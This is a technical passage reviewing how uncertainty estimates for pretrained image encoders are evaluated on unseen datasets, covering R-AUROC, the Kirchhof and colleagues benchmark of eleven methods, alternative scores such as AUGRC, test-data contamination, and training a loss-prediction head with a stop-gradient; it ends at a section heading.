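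For an encoder without a classifier, the decision is the embedding e(x) itself. Kirchhof and colleagues take the loss from Recall@1, which metric-learning researchers already used to judge embeddings. The loss for an image is 0 if its nearest neighbour has the same class and 1 if it has a different class, so Recall@1 is 1 minus the average loss. The R-AUROC is the AUROC of u(x) at predicting this loss:

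R-AUROC = P(u(wrong image) > u(correct image)) + ½ · P(u(wrong image) = u(correct image))

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on every image in the new dataset and store the embedding, the uncertainty and the label.
2. For each image, find the other image with the most similar embedding.
3. Mark the image as correct if the two labels match and as wrong if they differ.
4. Report the share of correct images as the Recall@1.
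5. Compute the AUROC of the uncertainties at picking out the wrong images.

The model needs no output for the new classes, because the labels are used only in step 3, to check whether two of them match. The uncertainty can be any real number, so the same test can compare a variance, an entropy and a predicted loss. If a dataset has no labels, Kirchhof and colleagues suggest cropping each image and checking whether the encoder matches the crop to its original, which gives a different loss but the same kind of score.

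Suppose a dataset has six photographs. Four have a nearest neighbour of the same species, and their uncertainties are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The other two have a nearest neighbour of a different species, and their uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.9. The Recall@1 is 4/6, or about 0.67. To compute the R-AUROC, we pair each of the two mismatched photographs with each of the four matched ones, which gives 8 pairs, and count the pairs in which the mismatched photograph has the higher uncertainty. The photograph at 0.9 is higher in all four of its pairs and the one at 0.4 is higher in two, so the R-AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

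These uncertainties are too high if they are read as probabilities of error. They average 0.47, but the model gets only a third of the photographs wrong. Dividing each uncertainty by 1.4 lowers the average to a third and leaves the R-AUROC at 0.75.

Kirchhof also considered judging uncertainties against disagreement between human labellers, or by whether they rise when an image is cropped. Measuring disagreement requires new labels from several people for every dataset. A method built specially for cropped images could easily score well on the cropping test without giving good uncertainties in general.

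### Whether a bad embedding harms every later task

The R-AUROC is useful for transfer only if a bad nearest neighbour says something about the tasks for which people will use the embedding. Kirchhof and colleagues defend this link with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write Y for the label and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because the encoder computes the embedding from the image alone,

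I(Y; e(x)) ≤ I(Y; x)

If the encoder has dropped information about the wing bars that distinguish two bird species, no classifier that reads only the embedding can recover it. This matters in practice, but Kirchhof and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that higher uncertainty about an embedding raises the loss in every downstream task, and that a wrong embedding makes the prediction wrong in any task.

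The inequality doesn't imply this, because it concerns an average over all images for one choice of labels and doesn't rank individual images. A small example shows that no single estimate could do what Kirchhof and colleagues describe. It keeps the encoder and the nearest neighbours fixed and changes only the labels.

| Photograph | Its nearest neighbour | Labelled by species | Labelled by whether the bird is flying |
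|---|---|---|---|
| Perched chiffchaff | Perched willow warbler | Wrong | Correct |
| Flying mallard | Swimming mallard | Correct | Wrong |

If the estimate gives the chiffchaff the higher uncertainty, its R-AUROC on these two photographs is 1 for species and 0 for flight. If the mallard gets the higher uncertainty, the scores are reversed. If both get the same uncertainty, the R-AUROC is 0.5 for each labelling. The average over the two labellings is 0.5 in all three cases.

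Even in the same task, a classifier may correctly label an image whose nearest neighbour is from the wrong class. The search for neighbours usually depends on the whole embedding, while a classifier trained on labelled birds can rely mainly on the few entries that separate a chiffchaff from a willow warbler. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that Recall@1 and accuracy are so highly correlated that the difference is negligible, but that correlation is between models. Encoders with better neighbours on ImageNet also tend to have better classifiers there, but the neighbour search and the classifier could still go wrong on different photographs.

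The argument is strongest for images that have lost nearly all kinds of information. A very dark or blurred photograph is hard to label by species, pose or habitat, so one number could indicate the difficulty of all three tasks fairly well. The argument is weakest for sharp photographs of similar species, where the difficulty comes from the user's choice of labels. Kirchhof's later thesis recommends uncertainty estimates specialized to each task. He expects a pretrained estimate to adjust to the user's loss after fine-tuning.

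### Models that make different errors

Two encoders usually find different neighbours for the same photographs, so they make different errors. Each encoder's R-AUROC measures how well its uncertainty ranks its own errors. Jaeger and colleagues analyse the same problem in ordinary classifiers. Many uncertainty methods change how the classifier is trained, for example by adding dropout or an extra loss, and this changes which predictions are wrong. In their illustration, three methods give identical confidence scores to pictures of apes and bears but get very different AUROCs, and the method that caused additional mistakes gets the highest.

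The ConfidNet paper introduced a small added network that predicts the probability of the true class, and reported better AUROCs than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced those results but noticed that dropout also made the classifier more accurate, with 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet. When they combined accuracy and confidence ranking into one score, dropout did better on both datasets.

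Kirchhof and colleagues have this problem too, because their methods train the encoder as well as the uncertainty estimate. They report Recall@1 next to R-AUROC, so readers can see the differences. But they chose each method's settings by R-AUROC, ruling out only settings with a Recall@1 below 0.1. With a vision transformer and HIB, a method that represents images as distributions, choosing by R-AUROC instead of Recall@1 raised R-AUROC by only 0.01 and lowered Recall@1 by 0.21.

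Researchers disagree about how to combine the two. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions as more are accepted, from the most confident to the least. Three of the same researchers later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. With 1,000 photographs, an error in the most confident prediction adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the 500th most confident.

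On CIFAR-10, they found that the AURC preferred one method over another that had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. A handful of confident errors out of 446 made the difference, and the images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Traub and colleagues therefore divide the accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the number accepted. The resulting score, the AUGRC, is the average share of all images that are both wrong and accepted. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. The score depends on just two numbers:

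AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

Lower scores are better. The same formula works for embeddings if Recall@1 replaces the accuracy and R-AUROC replaces the AUROC. Suppose encoder A has a Recall@1 of 0.9 and an R-AUROC of 0.70, while encoder B has 0.7 and 0.80. Encoder A scores 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.1 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.032 and encoder B scores 0.2 · 0.7 · 0.3 + ½ · 0.09 = 0.087. Even with a perfect R-AUROC of 1, encoder B would score 0.045, so the ornithologist should choose encoder A despite its lower R-AUROC.

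The choice of score changes published rankings. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues examined. But *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found close agreement in another field, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the AUGRC and a variant of the AURC. It kept the AURC variant because that variant gives more weight to confident errors. That could be the right choice for a user who accepts only the few most confident predictions and needs them to be correct. An ornithologist who accepts the predictions for 80% of the photographs has less reason to care whether an error ranked first or 500th in confidence.

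Two other proposed measures don't solve the problem. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) reports that a competing method's AUROC was suspiciously high for its accuracy, and relies mainly on the area under the precision–recall curve instead. But that score also depends on how many errors a model makes. Jaeger and colleagues note that when errors are the positive class, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the AURC to mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images and counts every accepted outlier as an error, so every accepted bird photograph from outside ImageNet would be an error, including the ones the ornithologist could identify from their neighbours.

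A combined score is useful for choosing a complete system, but a system with a good encoder can score well even if its uncertainty estimate is poor. To compare the estimates themselves, a researcher can attach them all to one frozen encoder. The estimates are then tested on the same errors, so R-AUROC compares them fairly.

### Few errors and tied scores

A better encoder makes fewer errors, so there are fewer to rank. In the example with six photographs, lowering one wrong photograph's uncertainty from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the R-AUROC from 0.75 to 0.625. Each wrong photograph determines an equal share of the score, so if there are ten, one of them can move it by up to 0.1.

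If an uncertainty estimate is no better than chance, its AUROC has a standard error of about √((w + c + 1) / (12wc)), where w is the number of images with wrong predictions and c the number with correct ones. With 1,000 images and 300 errors this is 0.02, but with only 10 errors it is 0.09. An AUROC of 0.59 would then be only one standard error above chance, which is weak evidence that the estimate works. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, and nearest neighbours aren't quite independent because one misplaced photograph can be the neighbour of several others.

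Traub and colleagues checked how stable their rankings were by drawing 500 random samples with replacement from each test set and ranking the methods on each sample. The same check would work for the R-AUROC. Kirchhof and colleagues trained each model several times from different starting points, which captures a different kind of variation because the test images stay the same.

Very confident models can also produce ties because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual 32-bit precision rounded many of a vision transformer's top probabilities to exactly 1, which erased their order. On CIFAR-10, where the model was 98.8% accurate, its AUROC was 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision. That difference is larger than many of the gains papers report for new methods, and the rounding puts class probabilities at a disadvantage against methods that output an unrestricted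 number.

### Errors that depend on the rest of the dataset

In the R-AUROC, whether a prediction is right depends on every other image in the dataset, as well as on the image and the model as in ordinary classification. If a species has only one photograph, the prediction for that photograph always counts as wrong, even if the photograph is sharp and the encoder is good. Adding a similar photograph of the same bird may make the first prediction correct, although the first photograph's embedding and uncertainty are unchanged.

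The neighbour may also cause the error. A blurred photograph of a finch could become the nearest neighbour of a clear photograph of a warbler. The clear photograph then counts as an error, and the R-AUROC is higher if the estimate gives it a high uncertainty. An estimate computed from one image at a time cannot detect either situation, so in many datasets even an excellent estimate of the uncertainty in individual images would score below 1.

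The number of classes and how narrow they are also affect R-AUROC. The test data of Kirchhof and colleagues contain 100 bird species, 98 car models and about 11,300 products, and Kirchhof calls these collections some of the hardest because their classes are so specialized. If someone merged the bird species into families, matching a chiffchaff to a willow warbler would no longer count as an error, and the remaining errors would probably include a larger share of blurred or obstructed photographs. An estimate that mostly measures image quality might then score much higher with the same model. An R-AUROC of 0.6 on birds and 0.7 on furniture therefore doesn't show that the estimate works better on furniture.

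Pooling datasets is even riskier. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on half of 1,000 bird photographs. The earlier estimate, which gives every ImageNet photograph an uncertainty of 0.1 and every bird photograph 0.9, cannot rank the photographs within either dataset. Its R-AUROC on the pooled images is still 0.74, because the model makes more errors on the birds. Kirchhof and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed ImageNet with their new datasets, and most methods' scores followed their ability to tell the datasets apart. A test of ranking within an unseen dataset should therefore compute the R-AUROC for each dataset separately and then average the results.

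### Whether the dataset is really unseen

A test of transfer also needs data that the model didn't train on. Kirchhof and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k, a fixed collection that anyone can search, and asked future users of the benchmark to keep the pretraining and test data separate. They chose bird, car and product collections that researchers already used for testing on unseen classes, and hoped this established use would keep the images out of pretraining data. That is a weak safeguard for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because photographs from public test sets also circulate on the web.

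Estimates of how much test data also appears in pretraining data vary widely. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) checked three popular vision-language benchmarks against three common pretraining datasets. In the worst case, 84% of a benchmark's images had a match in the pretraining data. The largest dataset searched had 100 million images, fewer than many models train on, so the true overlap could be higher.

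*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) found almost no overlap between its web-sourced training data and 25,417 test images. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 possible matches, but people who inspected them confirmed only 15 overlapping images. Removing those 15 changed Recall@1 by at most 0.02 percentage points for each of three models. The two audits used different test sets and training data, so they don't contradict each other. But counting every flagged pair would have exaggerated the overlap about eightyfold, which is a reason to distrust high figures that nobody has checked by eye.

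Searches for leaked medical images can give very different results depending on the embedding model. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) searched a collection of figures from medical articles for near-duplicates of images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. One embedding model flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and another flagged 4.2%. A manual check of every flagged image found that the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Most encoders produce similar embeddings for chest X-rays of different people, so a similarity threshold cannot easily separate a leaked image from an ordinary one.

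A dataset can be "unseen" because none of its images appeared in training, because none of its classes did, or because nothing of the same kind did. ImageNet includes goldfinches and juncos, so a warbler dataset can be new to an ImageNet model only in the first two senses. Even the first sense can be hard to check for satellite images. *MMATR-X* (2026), which describes a model for optical and radar images, reports that a search for duplicates found 160 training images in one test set, because both datasets had drawn on the same source. Removing them lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points. But many satellite datasets don't record where or when each image was taken, so the paper could not always rule out that the model had trained on another image of the same place.

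Checking for plain copies is becoming easier. *FineVision* (2025), an open training collection, compared its images with 66 public test sets and released the embeddings of the test images, so other developers can run the same search on their own data. But none of these audits measured the effect on uncertainty estimates, and a small effect on accuracy doesn't guarantee a small effect on the R-AUROC. If an encoder has memorized some test images, a loss-predicting head trained alongside it may have learned to give those images a low uncertainty. If their nearest neighbours also share their class, the R-AUROC rises even though the uncertainty estimates transfer no better. A researcher who has a list of the overlapping images can test for this by recomputing the R-AUROC without them.

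## A controlled comparison of eleven methods on unseen datasets

In 2023, Kirchhof and colleagues trained eleven uncertainty methods on ImageNet-1k and tested them on birds, cars and shop products. The methods shared the same networks, upstream data and tuning budget, so the comparison is much fairer than comparing scores from separate papers. Even the best methods ranked errors on the new data only a little better than chance, and a model's score on ImageNet was almost no help in predicting which methods would do best.

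### Training and test data

Kirchhof and colleagues combined each of the eleven methods with two networks, a ResNet-50 and a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-Medium), giving 22 combinations. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them for 32 more passes over ImageNet with each method's own loss.

The test photographs came from CUB-200-2011 (birds), CARS196 (cars) and Stanford Online Products (items for sale on eBay). Kirchhof and colleagues used half of each collection's classes for testing and a quarter (50 species for the birds) for validation, which meant choosing settings such as the learning rate. They left the last quarter unused. For each combination, they tried about ten settings, kept the one with the highest R-AUROC on the validation classes, and repeated it with three random seeds. The main scores are averages over the three collections and the three seeds.

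### The eleven methods

Five of the methods can use the entropy over ImageNet's thousand classes as their uncertainty estimate. Four use the spread of a distribution around the embedding, one uses a predicted loss, and one uses the length of the embedding.

| Method | How it works | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | Ordinary classifier | Class entropy |
| Ensemble | Ten classifiers that share one encoder | Class entropy, or disagreement between the classifiers |
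| MC dropout | Ten predictions with random units switched off | Class entropy, or disagreement between the predictions |
| SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) | Classifier that also gives a variance for its class scores | Class entropy |
| HET-XL (heteroscedastic classifier) | Classifier that averages its predictions over a bell curve around the embedding | Class entropy, or the size of the bell curve |
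| Loss prediction | Classifier with an extra head that predicts its loss | Predicted loss |
| InfoNCE | Encoder trained to match two crops of the same photograph | Higher for shorter embeddings |
| MCInfoNCE | InfoNCE with distributions in place of points | Spread |
| HIB (hedged instance embeddings) | Distributions trained to match when two images share a class | Spread |
| ELK (expected likelihood kernel) | Distributions compared with one distribution per class | Spread |
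| nivMF (non-isotropic von Mises–Fisher) | Like ELK, but class distributions can be wider in some directions | Spread |

Most of these estimates add little computing time once training is over. A ResNet-50 classifier took 3.7 milliseconds per image, and the methods that predict a spread took 3.8. MC dropout took 13.1 because it runs the network ten times.

### How MCInfoNCE learns a spread

MCInfoNCE had the highest score in the benchmark and is the least obvious of the methods, because nobody labels the training images as clear or ambiguous. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) developed it from InfoNCE, a common way of training encoders without class labels.

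InfoNCE crops each photograph twice at random and trains the encoder to pick out which crops belong together. It scales every embedding to length 1, so the embeddings are points on a sphere and the dot product z·z⁺ measures how similar two of them are. The loss is the negative logarithm of a match probability:

match probability = exp(t · z·z⁺) / Σ exp(t · z·z′)

Here z⁺ is the embedding of the crop's partner, the sum is over comparisons with crops of other photographs, and the constant t sets how sharply the probability changes with similarity.

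MCInfoNCE replaces each point with a distribution. The encoder outputs a centre μ(x) and a concentration κ(x), which define a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's version of a bell curve:

p(z | x) = C(κ(x)) · exp(κ(x) · μ(x)·z)

The factor C makes the total probability 1. A large κ gives a narrow distribution around the centre, while a κ near zero spreads it over the whole sphere, so the uncertainty estimate is u(x) = 1/κ(x). During training, the method draws random points from each crop's distribution and computes a match probability for each draw.

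The matching task can teach the encoder when to use a wide distribution. Suppose a blurred crop is equally likely to show either of two birds with quite different embeddings. If the encoder puts a narrow distribution on one bird, the match probability is 0.99 when that bird is the right one and 0.01 when it isn't, for an average loss of 2.3. If the distribution covers both birds, about half the draws give 0.99 and half give 0.01, whichever bird is right, so the average match probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.7. For a sharp crop that can only show one bird, the narrow distribution has the lower loss.

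Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh proved that the loss is lowest when the predicted distributions match the true ones, up to a rotation of the sphere, provided there are unlimited other photographs to compare against. The proof assumes that a hidden vector generates each image, that these vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, and that the possible vectors for a given image follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution. Real photographs may not satisfy these assumptions.

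The benchmark may also have used a weaker version of the method. In the example, the wide distribution has an advantage because the loss follows the original paper and averages the match probabilities before taking the logarithm. The formula that Kirchhof and colleagues give for the benchmark takes the logarithm of each draw's match probability and then averages. The wide distribution would then also have a loss of 2.3, so the encoder would gain nothing from it. The proof doesn't cover this version. If the code follows the formula, the benchmark could understate what MCInfoNCE can do.

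Even a correct spread for a probabilistic embedding would leave some errors undetected. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains that the spread reflects blur, occlusion or multiple meanings in the image itself, so a sharp photograph of a willow warbler should get a narrow distribution even if its nearest neighbour is a chiffchaff, a different species.

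### Scores on the new datasets

MCInfoNCE had the highest average R-AUROC, 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. Each average covers the three collections and three seeds, but evidently only one network. The MCInfoNCE average is for the ResNet-50 and the loss prediction average is for the ViT-Medium, since no setting of MCInfoNCE on the ViT-Medium scored much above 0.51. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the network.

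| Rank by R-AUROC | ResNet-50 | ViT-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCInfoNCE | Loss prediction |
| 2 | nivMF | ELK |
| 3 | ELK | SNGP |
| 4 | Loss prediction | nivMF |
| 5 | HIB | HIB |
| 6 | Ensemble | HET-XL |
| 7 | InfoNCE | CE |
| 8 | MC dropout | Ensemble |
| 9 | HET-XL | MC dropout |
| 10 | SNGP | InfoNCE |
| 11 | CE | MCInfoNCE |

MCInfoNCE ranked first on one network and last on the other. Kirchhof attributes this to the centres and the spreads pulling the shared encoder in different directions during training. On the ViT-Medium, the pull from the centres was orders of magnitude stronger than the pull from the spreads. Loss prediction and ELK did well on both networks, so they are safer choices than MCInfoNCE for an untested network.

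An R-AUROC of 0.569 has limited practical value. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 2,000 of the ornithologist's 10,000 photographs, and the specialist can check 2,000. If the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, a specialist who checks the most uncertain photographs would find about 520 errors at an AUROC of 0.569, compared with about 400 by checking photographs at random.

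For comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on other photographs of the test classes and used its class entropy as the uncertainty estimate. This estimate scored 0.68 and would find about 730 errors in the same example. Kirchhof calls this a loose bound, because a zero-shot method isn't trained on the new classes and has to use one estimate for all three collections. MCInfoNCE's score was about 38% of the way from chance to 0.68.

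Embeddings transferred much better than uncertainty estimates. When Kirchhof and colleagues chose settings by Recall@1 instead, the best zero-shot ResNet-50 reached 0.48, compared with 0.54 for a ResNet-50 trained on the test classes. The ornithologist could therefore expect a pretrained encoder to find matching birds almost as well as one trained on those species, but to be much worse at flagging wrong matches.

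### Why class entropy and ensembles did badly

Class entropy came last among the ResNet-50s, but the reference model with a score of 0.68 also used class entropy. The reference model computed entropy over the bird species, car models and products in the test, while the zero-shot model computed it over ImageNet's classes. The problem therefore seems to be at least partly the list of classes, not entropy itself.

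Later results support this. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, tested the class entropy of a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. Its R-AUROC was 0.608 on birds, 0.591 on products and 0.554 on cars, and the average of 0.584 is higher than that of any method in the 2023 comparison. The network and its training dataset were also larger, so the longer class list may not be the only reason. The 2023 paper's conclusion that spread and loss prediction outperform class probabilities is true of most of its methods, but it isn't a general rule. SNGP is another exception, since it uses entropy over ImageNet-1k's classes and still came third on the ViT-Medium.

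The ensemble's poor result is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks. To save computation, Kirchhof and colleagues trained ten classifiers on one shared encoder, whereas an ordinary deep ensemble consists of separate networks. If the shared encoder embeds a photo of a warbler in the wrong place, all ten classifiers receive that same embedding and may well agree. Separate encoders would probably misplace different birds, so disagreement between the networks could be more informative.

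Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, tested separate encoders, training ten at a time from different random seeds. They proved that the variance of an image's ten embeddings, the obvious measure of disagreement, can be arbitrarily large even when every prediction made from those embeddings agrees. For example, two encoders' embeddings can be identical except for a rotation, and a classifier trained on each would make the same predictions.

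Their alternative is to find, for each pair of encoders, the 100 reference images closest to a photograph in each embedding space and measure how much the two sets overlap. A large overlap should mean that the embedding is reliable.

They tested true ensembles of small ResNets on CIFAR-10, after training them without labels on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each image, they measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings. With one common training method, the rank correlation with this accuracy was 0.13 for neighbour overlap and −0.08 for low variance. A true ensemble can therefore contain some information that transfers, but only if one compares the encoders in the right way. The benefit was small, and the average length of the embeddings did slightly better, at 0.16.

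### ImageNet scores do not identify the best model

ImageNet results were a poor guide to which pretrained models would give good uncertainty estimates on new datasets. Kirchhof and colleagues compared R-AUROC on ImageNet and on the new datasets for every model they had trained, including those with settings they later rejected. Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

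If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.09 means that the model with the higher ImageNet score also does better on new data in about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Kirchhof and colleagues found no useful relation within individual methods either, so choosing a method first and then tuning it on ImageNet would not solve the problem.

Part of the low correlation could be noise. The downstream scores all lie between about 0.44 and 0.58, a range narrow enough for small random differences to change their order. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because another test on ImageNet predicted the same scores much better. That test crops each image further and measures how often the smaller crop gets a higher uncertainty than the original. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.54 with downstream R-AUROC, which corresponds to choosing the better model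 in about 69% of pairs.

Cropping may work better as a test because it doesn't depend on ImageNet's classes. A crop that removes a bird's head makes the bird harder to identify whether the alternatives are "goldfinch" and "junco" or two species of warbler. But a model can get a high R-AUROC on ImageNet by learning which of ImageNet's classes are easy to confuse, which is of little use for other classes.

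The cropping test is better for ruling out bad models than for choosing among good ones. ELK on the ViT-Medium gave the crop a higher uncertainty in 99% of cases on the new data, so a better model could hardly score higher. Because the correlation of 0.54 was calculated across all the methods together, some of it may come from differences between methods rather than between settings of the same method.

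These results also limit the usefulness of the large ImageNet rankings by Galil and colleagues. Those rankings compare existing classifiers rather than uncertainty methods, so their correlation might be higher, but an ornithologist has no good reason to assume it is.

### The trade-off with embedding quality

Users need both good embeddings and good uncertainty estimates, but for many methods the settings that improved one made the other worse. Kirchhof and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between Recall@1 and R-AUROC across the settings of each combination. They report a negative correlation for 15 of the 22 combinations, although their plots show 14.

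Most of these correlations are weaker than about 0.6 in either direction and could easily be due to chance, because each comes from only about a dozen training runs. Five combinations are clearly negative, such as SNGP on the ResNet-50 at −0.86, and two are clearly positive, InfoNCE and MCInfoNCE on the ResNet-50 at 0.72 and 0.60.

A method can rank very differently on Recall@1 and R-AUROC. With settings chosen for Recall@1, the plain classifier was among the best three methods on both networks, but its R-AUROC was the lowest on the ResNet-50. Loss prediction, however, had an R-AUROC of 0.568 and a Recall@1 of 0.53, close to the best Recall@1 in the main comparison, 0.57 for nivMF. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore left open whether the two goals generally conflict. The conflict could come from training for both on one shared encoder, in which case a different training procedure might remove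 it.

### The ranking changes for out-of-distribution detection

Kirchhof and colleagues also used their models to tell ImageNet photographs from those in the new collections, and many of the rankings reversed. On the ResNet-50, ELK fell from third place to last and nivMF from second to eighth. InfoNCE rose from seventh to first, and the plain classifier from last to fourth.

Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between their places in detection and in ranking is −0.57 on the ResNet-50 and −0.43 on the ViT-Medium. Eleven methods are too few to establish that the relation is negative, and SNGP did well at both tasks on the ViT-Medium, coming first in detection and third in ranking.

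Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the reversal to the length of the embeddings. An encoder responds strongly to features it learned in training, such as the texture of fur, and an image with few of these features gets a shorter embedding. *T2FNorm* (2023) gives the same explanation for why familiar images generally have longer embeddings. In the benchmark, length alone distinguished ImageNet photographs from the new ones with an AUROC of 0.73, even though InfoNCE training ignores length.

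Class entropy depends indirectly on the length of the embedding. A classifier computes its class scores from the embedding, so a shorter embedding brings the scores closer together. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the embedding's length changes the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes is the same but the entropy is higher, so an unfamiliar image tends to look uncertain.

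Whether embedding length helps depends on the detector. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a popular detector that measures how far an embedding lies from the typical embeddings of the training classes. In the networks studied, this distance grew with length, so the detector missed unfamiliar images with short embeddings. Lengthening the embeddings of unfamiliar images made them easier to detect.

Within a collection of bird photographs, embedding length may mostly reflect how much each photograph resembles ImageNet, and that resemblance need not indicate whether the photograph's nearest neighbour is the right species. That would explain why InfoNCE was first at detection on the ResNet-50 but only seventh at ranking. Park and colleagues found length more useful on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its everyday classes, such as cats and trucks, are closer to those in ImageNet.

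Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that spread and predicted loss measure aleatoric uncertainty, while length measures epistemic uncertainty. The results support this only indirectly, because neither test separates the causes of uncertainty. A method could rank bird images badly for many reasons besides measuring the wrong kind of uncertainty.

### Tuning with labels from the new datasets

The models never trained on the new collections, but Kirchhof and colleagues used labelled photographs from them to choose the settings. An ornithologist would need labelled photographs of other bird species to do the same. Some methods depend heavily on this choice. On the ResNet-50, MCInfoNCE scored from about 0.45 to 0.57 depending on the settings, and ImageNet scores would not have shown which settings to use. The published scores are therefore probably higher than a user without labels could expect.

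The hyperparameter search was also limited to ten runs per method. That may be enough for the plain classifier, where only the learning rate varied, but Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed good settings for methods with many options, such as SNGP. They also changed some methods. For HIB, they replaced part of the loss to stabilize training and removed a term that regularizes the distributions. A low rank is therefore stronger evidence against the version of a method in the benchmark than against the idea behind it.

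MCInfoNCE doesn't use class labels, and Kirchhof and colleagues took its success as a sign that unsupervised methods can learn transferable uncertainty. But its encoder had already been pretrained on ImageNet, probably with labels, so the result shows only that the last stage of training can do without them.

Later work has partly repeated the comparison. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues rebuilt loss prediction on a larger vision transformer and got a similar score. They then changed the training and used a larger upstream dataset, which raised the average on the same three collections to about 0.608. This confirmation is useful but not independent, because three of the benchmark's four authors also wrote the later paper. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) extended the approach to satellite and aerial images.

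## Pretraining an uncertainty head on millions of images

In the 2023 comparison, loss prediction came within 0.001 of the best score and did well on both networks. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues chose it as the basis for an uncertainty estimate that people can download with a pretrained encoder and use without further training. They made the training faster and more stable, and switched from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, which has more than ten times as many images. Their estimate ranked errors better than chance on eleven of twelve new datasets, but on average it was hardly better than the entropy of an ordinary ImageNet-21k classifier.

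The spread-based methods had also done well in 2023. Kirchhof preferred loss prediction because it adapts to whatever loss a user cares about and, unlike MCInfoNCE, needs no random draws during training.

### Learning to predict a loss

A classifier's loss on a photograph is usually −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.61 gives a loss of 0.5, and a probability of 0.14 gives a loss of 2.0. The training photographs have labels, so their losses can be computed, and the uncertainty head learns to output a higher number from a photograph's embedding when the loss is higher. The ornithologist's photographs have no labels, so their losses are unknown, but the head still outputs a number, u(x), for each of them.

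*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) used a module like this to choose which images people should label next. It started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly added 1,000 more with high predicted losses. The final classifier was 91.0% accurate, compared with 90.6% when the images were chosen by class entropy and 87.6% when they were chosen at random.

The module helped more in pose estimation, where a network locates the joints of a body and has no class probabilities. The predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for an entropy adapted to the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with their own version in *Learning to Rank for Active Learning*. Class entropy did best on classification, and loss prediction did best on pose estimation and crowd counting. These results already suggested that a loss-predicting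 head would have trouble beating entropy on classification.

### Keeping the head from changing the encoder

In the 2023 benchmark, the classifier and the head trained together on the sum of two terms:

total loss = classifier loss + (u(x) − classifier loss)²

The squared term treats the classifier loss as a fixed target, so the classifier can't reduce this term by making its own loss easier to predict. But both terms still change the encoder that the classifier and the head share. When Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues trained a vision transformer this way, the two tasks pushed the encoder in conflicting directions, and performance on both eventually got worse. The benchmark's training runs had avoided most of this decline by stopping after roughly 12 passes through the data, but stopping early also limits how much the head can learn from a larger dataset.

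They solved this with a stop-gradient between the encoder and the uncertainty head. When a network is trained, a correction called the gradient passes backward from the loss through every layer that contributed to it. The stop-gradient keeps the head's gradients from reaching the encoder, so they change only the head. The embeddings and the classifier are then exactly what they would have been without the head. Kirchhof also tried PCGrad, a method for reconciling the gradients of conflicting tasks, but it didn't work in preliminary experiments.

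The stop-gradient had precedents. Yoo and Kweon had blocked the module's gradient after 120 of 200 passes on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues had trained the module entirely separately. Kirchhof points out that the stop-gradient gives the same result as training the encoder and classifier first, freezing them, and then training the head. The ornithologist can therefore add a head to an encoder they already use without changing the embeddings in their reference collection.

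Freezing the encoder also makes training much faster, because a frozen encoder always produces the same embedding for the same crop. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues stored the embeddings of 92 million random crops, about seven passes through ImageNet-21k, and trained the head on those. For ViT-Large, a large vision transformer, this took 2 hours and 26 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 18 days for the standard procedure.

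The shorter time doesn't include creating the stored embeddings, which requires the encoder to process every crop once. The method therefore saves the most time for people who train many heads on one encoder, as Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues did when they tried 16 variations of their training procedure with five runs each.

### Ranking losses instead of matching them

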